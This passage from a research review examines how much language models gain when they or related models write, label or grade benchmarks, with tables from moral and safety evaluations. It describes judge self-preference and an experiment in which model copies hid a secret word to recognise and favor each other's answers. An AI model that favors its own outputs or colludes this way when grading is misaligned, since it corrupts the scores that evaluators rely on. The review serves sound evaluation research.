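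Xu and colleagues also isolated the effect of writing by replacing the grader with MetricX-QE, an automatic measure of translation quality unrelated to the three models. They isolated the effect of grading by having the models grade translations of human-written texts.

| What the model does | Gemini | GPT | Claude | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | 0.124 | 0.239 | 0.093 | 0.152 |
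| Grades the translations | 0.302 | 0.443 | 0.303 | 0.349 |
| Both | 0.261 | 0.294 | 0.550 | 0.368 |

Having a model both write and grade the test produced a larger bias than writing alone for all three models, but a larger bias than grading alone only for Claude. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, though they caution that the grading results aren't directly comparable with the others because the texts were different. The results support a narrower conclusion, that the bias grows considerably when the model that wrote a test also grades it.

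Most of these figures use the other two models' rankings as the baseline, and those models have biases of their own. Only human graders could show which of the three rankings was closest to the truth. The estimate for writing is more reliable because it was checked against MetricX-QE, which is from outside the three model families.

Models gained an advantage from writing the texts partly because they wrote poorly in these languages. The same short phrases recurred at least ten times in 22.3% of Gemini's texts, and Gemini was better than the other models at turning its own repetitive text into normal English. The advantage from writing was smaller on the 50 most varied texts from each set of 200 than on the 50 least varied. It fell from 0.240 to 0.170 for Gemini and from 0.296 to 0.195 for GPT, while Claude's advantage of 0.205 became a disadvantage of 0.045.

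With English source texts, no model's self-bias exceeded 0.15 in either direction. The researchers also had the models write and grade open-ended chatbot questions. In English and Korean, Gemini and Claude ranked themselves within 0.07 ranks of neutral, but GPT-4.1 placed itself about 0.2 ranks higher than the others did. A moral benchmark in English should therefore be less affected by distinctive writing than the Bemba tests were, though a particular model may still favor itself.

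Even a tiny bias can decide which model ranks first when scores are close. On Chinese-to-English translations, nearly all grades were close to the maximum of 6, and each model still gave itself the highest average, by 0.002 for Gemini, 0.001 for GPT and 0.049 for Claude.

### A strict pipeline that looked biased against its own family

In *PRISM-VLM*, Park and Kim (2026) found much smaller effects in a benchmark for models that answer questions about images. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro each ran a separate version of the benchmark on the same 200 items. Each wrote its own trap questions and other additions, then graded the answers. The composite score combines seven skills on a scale from 0 to 1.

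| Candidate | GPT-5 version | Claude version | Gemini version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.691 | 0.629 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.656 | 0.549 | 0.659 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.604 | 0.503 | 0.591 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.302 | 0.290 | 0.366 |

The candidates ranked in the same order on all three versions. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.100 higher on its own family's version than on the other two, and GPT-5 mini scored 0.057 higher. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.044 lower on the Claude version, which Park and Kim describe as stricter on its own family.

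But every candidate scored lowest on the Claude version. Double-centering and rescaling turn the three figures into small advantages of similar size (0.042 for Claude, 0.037 for GPT and 0.034 for Gemini). This adjustment assumes that a strict version lowers every candidate's score by the same number of points, but Haiku had a lower score to begin with. On the Claude version, Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash each scored 87% of their average on the other versions, and the other two candidates scored 84%. By that measure, Claude's family had little or no advantage. Four candidates and 200 items are too few to show which adjustment is right.

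A second test changed only the judge. GPT-5 wrote all the additions, and both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers. Claude scored Haiku 0.046 higher than GPT-5 did, while the other three candidates gained at most 0.016. This looks like mild family preference, though a few lenient verdicts on one skill could account for most of the difference. The composite is a harmonic mean, so it depends heavily on a model's weakest skill. Haiku's weakest is keeping a correct answer when the user pushes back, which it did 7.8% of the time on the full benchmark. Raising that to 9.8% would lift its composite from 0.305 to 0.344.

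The judges had little room for favoritism because they mostly compared each answer with a recorded answer or an explicit rule. GPT-5 disagreed with the majority of human graders on only 0.9% of a sample of verdicts (kappa = 0.97).

### Same-family pairs scored against human labels

Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool to Teammate*, looked for a family effect in labels for 80 tutoring conversations. The labels recorded, for example, whether a student wanted to understand a problem or just get the answer. A coding agent repeatedly revised the instructions for a second model, which did the labeling. The researchers paired three agents with three labelers and used kappa to measure each pair's best agreement with human labels.

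| Agent that wrote the instructions | GPT-5.2 labels | Claude Opus 4.5 labels | Gemini 3 Pro labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Claude Code | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemini | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

No agent did better with its own family's labeler than with the best labeler from another family. Agreement averaged 0.92 for same-family pairs and 0.90 for the others, a small difference for 80 conversations. The agents had also tuned their instructions on those conversations. In a separate check with GPT-5.2 as the labeler, average agreement on conversations the agents hadn't used was only 0.72 to 0.78.

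The researchers suggest that same-family pairs reach their best result in fewer revisions. This was true for Codex and Gemini, but Claude Code needed seven revisions with Claude and five with GPT-5.2.

This null result is weak evidence about whether a model gains an advantage from being scored against its own labels, because "same family" refers here to the model that wrote the instructions and the model that followed them. They were scored against human labels, so an error they shared lowered their score, whereas it would have raised the score if one of them had supplied the answer key. A builder can reasonably let one model write labeling instructions for another in its family, provided that people supply the labels used for checking.

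### Reporting a related candidate separately

When human labels aren't available, benchmark builders may still want to include a candidate from the labeler's family. *BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of paired biomedical claims, includes one. Candidates decide whether two findings conflict and, if so, whether a difference in patients, location or method explains the conflict. A Qwen2.5 model labeled the test set, and one of the candidates was Qwen3-8B.

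The results list Qwen3-8B in a separate block with the note "caveat applies". Bold type marks the best result among unrelated systems, and underlining marks the best overall result if it is a different one. Mistral-7B is the unrelated reference model, and the headline table for the main test set includes Mistral but not Qwen.

A reader can treat a score like Qwen's as an upper bound on what the model would get from an unrelated labeler that was equally easy to match. This assumes that being from the labeler's model family doesn't lower a model's score, which is usually reasonable for fixed labels but not for judges, since some give lower scores to models from their own family. The bound is most useful when the related model loses. Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 0.336 on conflicts that context explains, against 0.502 for Mistral, and favoritism toward Qwen can't account for that deficit.

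Qwen3-8B's lead over Mistral on another measure is harder to interpret. Qwen3-8B matched 75.9% of the labels and Mistral 58.8%, but always answering "no conflict" would have matched 71.3%. Their kappas were almost equal, at 0.265 and 0.251, so most of the 17-point lead may come from how often each model answers "no conflict". Qwen3-8B may favor that answer, as the labeler does, because the two models are related or because the answer is usually correct.

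Hossain and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B relabel about 1,000 pairs, and it agreed with the original labels on 64% of them (kappa 0.20). Llama saw only the claims, while the original labeler also saw the abstracts, so the disagreement doesn't show which labels were wrong. There were no human labels to check either set against. Still, a score could change by up to 36 points depending on the labeler, which is more than Qwen's lead.

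### What makes the advantage large or small

The simplest predictor of the advantage's size is how many labels would change under another labeler or a human check. In *SILENCER*, about 12% of the mathematics labels were wrong, while replacing GPT-5 with human graders in *PRISM-VLM* would have changed about 1% of the verdicts. Moral benchmarks can fall anywhere in this range or beyond it. Any advantage is likely to be concentrated in the items where labelers disagree most, so a builder should report it separately for those.

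The size of the advantage also depends on how much discretion the judge has. Xu and colleagues' judges gave an overall grade for quality and showed a clear bias, while Park and Kim's mostly applied fixed criteria. Moral rubrics that break an answer into small pass-or-fail items are closer to Park and Kim's design, but they leave more to interpretation than checking a count of objects in an image. Even the better MoReBench judges sometimes disagreed with human graders.

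Stronger models should reduce the advantage in mathematics. The models that wrote the tests in *SILENCER* date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models make far fewer mistakes on questions of that difficulty. As models label more accurately, their labels also agree more, so each has less to gain from being the labeler. Contested dilemmas have no correct answer key, so whether the labels converge depends on the values that developers train into the models. Greater ability alone therefore won't remove the advantage there.

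The advantage can therefore be larger for moral verdicts than for mathematics. If two labelers that never vary their answers disagree on 20% of a set of dilemmas, each scores 20 points higher on its own answer key than on the other's, more than twice the 8.4-point estimate for mathematics.

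## How large the advantage is on moral verdicts and value tags

A model gains an estimated 10 points (or slightly less) to 24 points from labeling its own test, depending on the dilemmas. Other models in its family seem to gain much less, though there is little evidence on them. A better test would have several models label the same dilemmas, then score at least two models from each labeler's family against every answer key. None of the closest moral studies does all of this. One changes the model that builds the benchmark but keeps many of the original labels. Others give many models the same dilemmas and report how often the models agree.

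### A moral benchmark rebuilt by a second model

In *MM-MoralBench*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models that can read images. They started from 116 vignettes written by psychologists, each describing a violation of one of six moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty). GPT-4o wrote ten versions of each vignette with new characters and places. It also wrote two lines of dialogue for the main character, one that broke the norm and one that didn't. An image generator drew the scenes, and three annotators voted on the best picture and dialogue for each. The tested models had to say whether the behavior was wrong, name the foundation it violated, and choose which of the two lines they would say.

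To check whether GPT-4o's role favored GPT models, the researchers built a second version with Gemini 1.5 Pro in its place. These are the overall scores of the five strongest candidates:

| Candidate | GPT-4o version | Gemini version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.771 | 0.729 | −0.042 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.710 | 0.694 | −0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.699 | 0.675 | −0.024 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.650 | 0.594 | −0.056 |
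| GLM-4.1V-9B | 0.628 | 0.584 | −0.044 |

GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro shrank by 2.6 points, from 6.1 to 3.5. That drop is the sum of the two families' advantages, so they average 1.3 points. GPT-5's score fell relative to Gemini's on all three tasks, by 3.7 points on judging the behavior, 1.5 on naming the foundation and 2.4 on choosing a line.

The unrelated candidates' results make this look less like mild favoritism. The three in the table fell by 4.1 points on average, almost as much as GPT-5, so GPT-5 had no visible advantage to lose. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 2.5 points less than that average. But the unrelated candidates' changes ranged from 2.4 to 5.6 points, so a gap of that size could easily arise because the new wording suits some models better than others.

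Yan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's role didn't inflate GPT-5's score, because GPT-5 came first on both versions and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.992. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ten candidates' scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, and a shift of two or three points for one family would barely change it.

The swap also changed the scenario writer more than the labeler. The foundation each scenario violates came from the psychologists' vignettes, and the models determined only what an acceptable line of dialogue would be. A labeler that chose every verdict could have had a larger effect.

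### Agreement between models as a set of scores

Many papers publish a table of how often each pair of models gives the same verdict. The table also shows how each model would score with any of the others as the labeler. If two models agree on 70% of dilemmas, each would score 70% against the other's labels. Where a family has two or more models, a rough measure of the family advantage is the average agreement between models in the same family minus the average agreement between models from different families.

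To find the own-label advantage, a benchmark builder also needs to know how often each model gives the same label when it labels an item again. Published tables usually list this rate as 100%, but repeated runs give a more realistic upper limit.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran each model three times on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. When two of the three runs agree and the third differs, one of the three possible pairs of runs still matches. Adding a third of the inconsistent posts to the fully consistent ones therefore gives the approximate chance that any two runs agree:

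| Model | Same verdict in all three runs | Estimated agreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.1% | 97.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.8% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.2% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 86.6% | 91.1% |

The models agreed with themselves 94.5% of the time on average. Different models agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, ranging from 63.4% to 77.3%. If each model had labeled the posts and then taken the test, it would have scored about 24 points higher on its own labels than on another model's. That is nearly three times the 8.4-point estimate for mathematics in *SILENCER*.

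The size of this gap depends partly on which models are compared and how many answers they can choose from. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 judged 500 moral items with two options each, and pairs of models agreed on 91.2% of items on average. A model that always repeated its own answers would therefore have agreed with itself only 8.8 percentage points more often than with another model, on average.

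The advantage also depends on whether the labeler and the candidates get the same instructions. van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the prompt for 100 posts, chosen so that four verdicts were equally common. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt (a separate field for standing instructions) changed 22.5%. A model that labeled these posts under one prompt and was tested under another would match its own labels only about 77% of the time. The sample had more hard-to-call posts than the full set, so the prompt doesn't explain all of the drop from 94.5%. Still, a builder who uses different prompts for labeling and testing could underestimate the labeler's advantage under matching prompts.

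### Relatives and strangers on the same dilemmas

The four models used on the Reddit posts all came from different developers, so their agreement isn't evidence about model family. Yan and colleagues do report "exceptionally high" consistency within model families, but they measured it by correlating models' scores across tasks and moral foundations. This shows that related models have similar strengths and weaknesses, but not that they give the same answers. Two models can each get 60% of the sanctity items right and miss different ones.

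Even this kind of similarity doesn't always follow family lines. Across the six foundations, GPT-4o's scores correlate at 0.98 with Gemini 2.5 Pro's and at 0.93 with GPT-5's. With only six scores per model, that difference is weak evidence, but there is no sign of a distinct GPT profile in these scores.

Data from Huang (2026), *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, allow models to be compared on each dilemma. The study covers five Claude models, three GPT models and two Gemini models. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other follows the rule. The models rated how acceptable each course was in 24 differently worded questions. A model's stance on a dilemma is the difference between its average ratings of the two courses. It ranges from −1 to 1, and its sign shows which course the model favors.

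The supplement lists these stances for 18 dilemmas. Treating each model's side as its verdict, and using the lowest reasoning setting tested for each model, gives the following agreement:

| Pair | Average share of dilemmas on the same side |
|---|---|
| One model at its lowest and highest reasoning settings | 90% |
| Two models from the same family | 76% |
| Two models from different families | 75% |

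The family advantage is one percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero with 18 dilemmas. It also depends on one unusual model, Gemini 3 Flash, which favored the greater good in three dilemmas where the other nine models favored the rule. Without that model, agreement is 77% within families and 79% between them.

Agreement varied widely between pairs of models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 took the same side in 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so either would have scored 94% on the other's labels. GPT-5.4 mini also agreed with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from another company, on 17, but with GPT-5.5, a larger model from its own family, on only 12. Many stances were close to zero, where a slight change in a rating can switch the side, so the counts for single pairs are rough.

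The stances of models in the same family are not always more similar to each other than to those of other models. Gemini 3 Flash's stances shared only 16% of their variance with those of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with an average of 20% with all the other models and settings, so Flash would gain nothing from having Flash-Lite as its labeler.

Related models can also share a tendency to answer "no" that has nothing to do with morality. Huang asked models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. On a scale where −1 means always answering "no" to both questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.74 with reasoning turned off. If a benchmark builder used Sonnet 4.5's answers to a single yes-or-no question as labels and then asked Haiku 4.5 the same question, their shared "no" would count as moral agreement. Sonnet 5 scored +0.07,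 so not every Claude model has this tendency.

A benchmark builder can avoid this problem by letting models state their decision in their own words and having another model record which option they chose. This leaves the judge much less room for favoritism than grading the quality of the decision would. When Huang did this, judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the responses.

### Clear cases and contested ones

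Labelers can only favor a candidate on dilemmas where the labelers disagree, so the advantage should nearly vanish on clear cases. Scherrer and colleagues divided MoralChoice (2023) into clear and ambiguous scenarios, and Yan and colleagues ran ten models on both parts. On the clear scenarios, nine of the ten scored at least 97.5%, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 99.9%. Two models with that score can disagree on at most about 0.2% of scenarios, so replacing one with the other as labeler could hardly change any candidate's score. On the ambiguous scenarios, scores ranged from 49% to 72%.

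In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) had five models from different developers judge 100 scenarios, first with reasoning off or at a minimum ("instant" mode) and then with light reasoning. Agreement was high in both modes, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 with light reasoning. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but handles more than two raters.

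In instant mode, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios. The 21 they disagreed on included pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, torturing someone to find a bomb, and editing human embryos. On those 21, pairs of models agreed only 54% of the time on average.

| Scenarios | Agreement between different models | Most a model could gain from its own labels |
|---|---|---|
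| 79 with unanimous verdicts | 100% | 0 points |
| 21 disputed | 54% | 46 points |
| All 100 | 90% | 10 points |

The gain over the full set is the gain on disputed scenarios multiplied by their share of the set, 46 × 0.21 ≈ 10. Dropping the unanimous scenarios to make the test harder would therefore more than quadruple the possible own-label advantage.

The 46-point figure is probably too high for a new set of contested dilemmas, because Madur identified the disputed scenarios by the same disagreement that the figure measures. Some of those disagreements would disappear if the models answered again, which may also explain part of the rise in agreement on the disputed scenarios, from 54% to 67%, when reasoning was on. A builder can avoid the problem by choosing dilemmas that people disagree about, or by using one set of models to find contested dilemmas and another to measure the advantage.

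The study has no sibling models, but comparing each model's instant and reasoning modes gives a rough idea of how much a very close relative would gain. Across the five models, turning on reasoning changed 25 verdicts, including 21 of the 105 on disputed scenarios. A model's two modes therefore agreed on 80% of disputed scenarios. Different models agreed on 54% in instant mode and 67% with reasoning, which suggests an advantage of roughly 13 to 26 points. Most siblings should gain less than this, because two modes of one model share the same weights.

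The 80% figure also shows that models are less consistent on contested dilemmas, which limits how much they can gain from their own labels. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found the same link on the Reddit posts. When a model's verdict on a post varied between identical runs, it was also more likely to change after the post was rewritten. Verdicts that no one was at fault changed in 54.0% of rewritten posts, compared with 8.9% for verdicts blaming the other party. The advantage is therefore largest on dilemmas where each model's verdicts are consistent but differ from other models' verdicts, and smaller where every model's verdicts vary between runs.

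### Value tags

Two models that agree an action is wrong may still disagree about which value it violates. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, people and models judged the same items and chose their reasons from fixed lists. For everyday wrongdoing, the list had ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises, and raters could pick more than one.

The paper measures agreement on these lists by dividing the number of principles both raters chose by the number that either chose. If one rater picks "harm" and the other picks "harm" and "respectfulness", their overlap is 0.5. For reasons with a single answer, the paper reports the share of choices that match.

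| Reason given | Between people | Between the three frontier models | Between the four Gemma-based models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongdoing | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
| Principles, duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
| Why an excuse succeeds or fails | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

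If one of the three frontier models supplied the principle tags for everyday wrongdoing, the other two would have an average overlap of 0.687 with them. The model that supplied the tags would score 1 if it repeated them exactly, so its advantage could reach 31 points, compared with 8.8 for verdicts from the same three models. The actual advantage would be smaller, because a model is unlikely to pick exactly the same principles every time. The two scales aren't identical, since overlap gives partial credit, but tags leave much more room for an own-label advantage.

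Four of the models are based on Gemma. Two are Google's Gemma 12B and 27B, and the other two are GaMS models, which a Slovenian university center built on Gemma. These four agreed with one another on reasons less than the three unrelated frontier models did. However, they are also weaker, and weaker models may choose reasons less consistently. They matched the majority of human raters on 79% to 86% of verdicts, compared with 88% to 89% for the frontier models. A fairer test of family would compare how often a Gemma model agrees with another Gemma model and with an unrelated model of similar ability.

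One item shows what could happen if a model supplied the tags. Someone reminds a driver to pay at a toll booth, and the driver says, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all seven models rejected the excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, but every model called it morally wrong. If any of these models wrote the answer key, a candidate that gave the reason most people chose would lose the point, and relabeling with another of the seven would not reveal the problem.

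Builders can reduce the labeler's influence by taking tags from people. *MM-MoralBench* took its moral foundations from the psychologists' vignettes, and the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed least on the task of naming the foundation when the writer changed. Gemini's lead on that task went from 6.2 to 7.7 points.

GPT-4o had much more control over the tags in the dataset that Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) built for *From Stability to Inconsistency*. It wrote more than 2,500 dilemmas, each with six possible actions, one for each moral foundation. It then graded its own work against 20 questions, and the researchers kept the 1,079 dilemmas with high grades and a good balance of foundations. One researcher checked 10% of the dilemmas by grading them by hand, and agreed with GPT-4o more than 92% of the time.

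That suggests the tags contain few obvious mistakes. But like other checks of finished labels, it doesn't show whether people or an unrelated model would choose the same tags from scratch.

GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, along with others from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families. Jotautaitė and colleagues asked for each model's preferences in several formats, from accepting or rejecting a single action to choosing among all six. GPT-4o's preferences were the most consistent across formats, and the other GPT models were among the next most consistent. GPT-4o may just be a consistent model, but it also wrote the actions, so each action may have illustrated its value especially clearly for GPT models. Repeating the test with actions from another writer would help separate the two explanations.

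### The case that all models share one moral profile

If models from every developer have much the same values, the labeler's family should matter very little. Jotautaitė and colleagues make a good case that the values are similar. When models chose among all six actions, those from all four families chose care and fairness most often and rarely chose sanctity or loyalty. The researchers think this may be because the developers work in Western industrialized countries and train on similar data. Yan and colleagues also found that the best closed models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had closely correlated moral scores. The frontier models in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* agreed on verdicts 91.2% of the time, compared with 88.1% for people.

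Models with similar overall preferences can give different verdicts on individual cases. Two models that each choose the caring action in 40% of dilemmas could choose it in the same dilemmas or in entirely different ones. The models that judged the Reddit posts still disagreed on 29% of them. Similar overall preferences therefore give little reason to expect a small own-label advantage.

The evidence is more persuasive about family advantage, which depends on models from the same family being more alike than models from different families. Huang's stances show almost no such difference, and the rebuilt *MM-MoralBench* shows at most a small one. These results cover only 18 dilemmas and one change of writer, so they could have missed an advantage of a few points. Pairs as similar as Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 5 also show that a particular labeler can still give an advantage to a particular model from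 its own family.

The difference between models and people may matter more than the family advantage. The frontier models matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of verdicts. Using one frontier model's labels instead of the human majority's would raise the other frontier models' scores by about 2.6 points, twice the average family effect in *MM-MoralBench*. The difference is much larger for reasons. On everyday wrongdoing, the frontier models' reasons had an overlap of 0.687 with one another and 0.350 with people's. People's reasons had an overlap of 0.420 with each other, so much of that gap comes from variation among people.

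A shared profile would distort an answer key for foundations such as sanctity, which covers purity and degradation. In the original research on the vignettes, people gave sanctity violations the highest average wrongness rating of the six foundations, 2.81 out of 4. In *MM-MoralBench*, GPT-5 scored 0.908 on fairness scenarios but only 0.636 on sanctity, and most other models also did poorly on sanctity. Models often treated violations of sanctity, loyalty and authority as acceptable, or attributed them to care or fairness. If one of these models had written the key, many of the others' mistakes would have counted as correct.

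A shared leaning also lowers the scores of candidates that don't have it. In one item from *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, someone who sold a customer a good truck claims to deserve that customer's recommendation. All the human raters considered this expectation reasonable, but the frontier models and both Gemma models rated it unreasonable. The GaMS models rated it more favorably. If any of the three frontier models were the labeler, a GaMS model that agreed with the human raters would lose the point.

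## How large the advantage is when models grade moral and safety answers

A judge that grades free text can favor an answer for its writing as well as its conclusion. On moral and safety answers, the reported gaps range from almost nothing to about 20 points on a 100-point scale. The largest gap comes mostly from leniency toward every model, and study design explains much of the remaining difference.

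### How MoReBench chose its judge

To choose a judge for *MoReBench*, the researchers had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 answer 100 of the dilemmas. Two human experts recorded which rubric items each answer met, and their marks agreed with a kappa of 0.75. The researchers picked one expert's marks at random as the reference, which gave them 7,176 verdicts for testing a dozen judges.

Each judge received an F1 score on five overlapping groups of answers. Three groups each contained one model's answers, and the other two divided the answers by role in the dilemma (advising a person or acting alone). The lowest of the five scores became the judge's rating, so a judge couldn't make up for grading one model's answers badly by grading another's well.

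This guards against a judge that is much less accurate for some models than for others. It can still miss favoritism, because F1 counts mistakes without regard to whom they help. For one verdict, such as "met",

F1 = 2 × items that judge and expert both marked "met" / (items the judge marked "met" + items the expert marked "met")

The judge's score for a group is the average of its F1 for "met" and its F1 for "not met". Suppose two models each meet 60 of 100 items according to the expert. The judge makes 20 mistakes on each model's answers, but they all help its relative and hurt the unrelated model:

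| Answers by | Items met, according to the expert | Items met, according to the judge | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's relative | 60 | 80 | 76.2 |
| Unrelated model | 60 | 40 | 80.0 |

The judge in this example put a 40-point gap between two equally good models, yet its lowest F1 score is 76.2. GPT-oss-120b was chosen as the benchmark's judge with a score of 76.29. Nothing suggests that its mistakes were this one-sided, but the F1 scores couldn't be used to detect it if they were. The researchers could check by counting, in the marks they already have, how often GPT-oss-120b wrongly passed items for each of the three models.

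A second judge from another family would also have cost little. On the same test, Qwen3-235B scored 75.28 for $0.86 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 75.03 for $1.70.

Zhu and Lazar kept GPT-oss-120b as the judge when they rescored the benchmark's answers with rewritten rubrics. This suited their purpose because any change in the scores then comes from the rubrics, but any favoritism in the judge remains in both sets of scores.

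In another comparison, GPT-5.4 was both judge and competitor. Eleven models wrote rubrics for 100 dilemmas, and GPT-5.4 compared each rubric with a human one, listing the considerations that appeared in only one of the two. A consideration counted only if a separate measure of text similarity also found no match in the other rubric. GPT-5.4's own rubrics ranked first, with 4.44 model-only considerations for every human-only one, and Claude Opus 4.6's ranked second, with 2.88.

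No other judge repeated the comparison, so some of GPT-5.4's lead may be favoritism. Leaving out GPT-5.4's rubrics lowers the overall ratio only from 2.26 to 2.11, so the conclusion that models add more considerations than people doesn't depend on that lead. But a judge that preferred model-written text in general could have raised every model's ratio.

### Every candidate as a judge

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) had the candidate models judge one another. Eight models answered questions from a Reddit forum. For each comparison, one of the eight judged two answers against a constitution, a written list of criteria for a value such as kindness or conservatism. The judge commented on each answer separately before choosing the better one or declaring a tie. It saw each pair in both orders, and contradictory choices counted as a tie. The prompts didn't say which model wrote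 each answer, and the models didn't see the constitution when answering.

From about 30,000 comparisons per constitution, the researchers estimated each judge's trust in each model, meaning the probability that the judge would pick that model's answer as the best of the eight. They gave more weight to judges that scored well themselves:

score of j = sum over i of (score of i × i's trust in j)

The researchers solve for all eight scores at once, and the scores add up to 1. Each model's score includes its trust in itself, so self-preference raises the score directly and also gives the model's other opinions more weight.

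With eight judges, neither effect is large. Suppose all eight models are equally good, so unbiased trust would be 0.125 everywhere, but one model's trust in itself is 0.1875, 50% more. Its score s satisfies s = 0.1875s + 0.125(1 − s), so s is 0.133, which is 11 points above average on the chess-style Elo scale the researchers use. Weighting all judges equally would give almost the same result. The models' actual scores for kindness ranged from 1435 to 1551, a spread of 116 points.

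Chang and colleagues also tested whether models score higher against a constitution they wrote themselves. Five models each wrote a constitution for conservatism, based on ten principles by the philosopher Russell Kirk, and the researchers scored all five against each version. A model's scores had a standard deviation of at most 16 Elo points across the versions, and models didn't appear to benefit from having written the constitution. Shifts of that size could still reorder close competitors, since six of the eight models in the main run on conservatism were within 24 points of one another. The test also can't show whether judges favor their own answers, because the same judges graded every version.

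Another of their experiments tested something closer to family advantage. The researchers told some copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to put a secret word in their answers and to prefer answers that contained it. As the number of these copies grew from one to five, their scores rose quickly. Three copies with other instructions kept roughly the same scores relative to one another. A developer with many models in the group could gain in the same way if its models favored one another's answers.

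A test on science questions shows a faint sign of family advantage. In it, 15 models judged one another's multiple-choice answers without seeing the correct ones. Their ranking was close to the true one, with a Kendall's tau of 0.77 (1 means identical order). Of the three models with no relative in the group, Grok 3 Mini fell from first to third, Kimi K2 fell from third to eighth, and DeepSeek V3 stayed sixth. Family advantage would produce this pattern, because a judge tends to pick the answer it would have chosen, but three models are too few to establish the effect.

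As an outside check, seven people, including some of the researchers, compared answers for kindness. The average distance between a person's trust scores and a model's was 0.313. The published average between people was also 0.313, but it includes each person's distance of zero from themselves. Without those zeros it is 0.366, so people differed more from one another than from the models. Each person made far fewer comparisons than each model did, which makes the people's scores noisier and could explain the gap. People and models broadly agreed, but the check doesn't isolate how judges treated their own answers.

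### Judges that take sides

A judge can also reward an answer for reaching the conclusion the judge prefers. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel et al., 2025) tested five models on questions that divide people, including 143 moral dilemmas. The models often took no side when they answered the questions themselves and could choose a neutral answer, but all five declared a tie much less often when they compared two short texts defending opposite sides. Scoring each text separately from 0 to 10 gave mixed results on the moral dilemmas, partly because the judges often gave two well-argued texts the same score.

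The judge's own model wrote both texts in each pair, so self-preference can't explain which side won. In moral dilemmas, the judges often used utilitarian reasoning, such as favoring the option that saves more lives. Such a judge would give better grades to a candidate with the same leaning, even if it couldn't recognize the candidate's writing and didn't find it unusually predictable.

Radharapu and colleagues also had different models argue the two sides in debates, and each judge still declared ties about as often. They consider this compatible with earlier findings of self-preference, but it is weak evidence of self-preference because they measured how often a judge took a side, not whose arguments won.

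A builder therefore can't assume that a model with balanced answers will be a neutral judge. In a related check, *MoReBench* used its already chosen judge to test whether the rubrics favored one conclusion over another. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group argued for the opposite one. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, and the difference was not statistically significant.

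The researchers assigned the conclusions at random, so each group would have had the judge's preferred side about half the time, and strong preferences on individual dilemmas would mostly have canceled out. Having the judge grade several texts for each side of the same dilemma would reveal those preferences.

### A one-point premium on mental-health replies

The largest reported gap on safety answers comes from Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*. Models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families each wrote 1,000 replies in simulated mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. A judge from each family rated every reply from 0 to 5 on qualities such as empathy and crisis handling, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score.

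The Gemini judge gave the Gemini replies an average of 4.14, and the other two judges gave them 3.16. Keeman and Keeman report the difference as a self-preference premium of 0.99. The GPT and Claude judges each scored their own family's replies 0.12 lower than the other judges did, which the researchers call mild self-criticism.

However, the Gemini judge was lenient with everyone and the Claude judge was strict with everyone. Subtracting each judge's average lead over the other two gives the same result as double-centering and rescaling by 3/2:

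| Judge | Average score, all replies | Lead over other judges, own family's replies | Lead over other judges, all replies | Family advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.56 | +0.99 | +0.70 | +0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 4.05 | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.67 | −0.12 | −0.64 | +0.52 |

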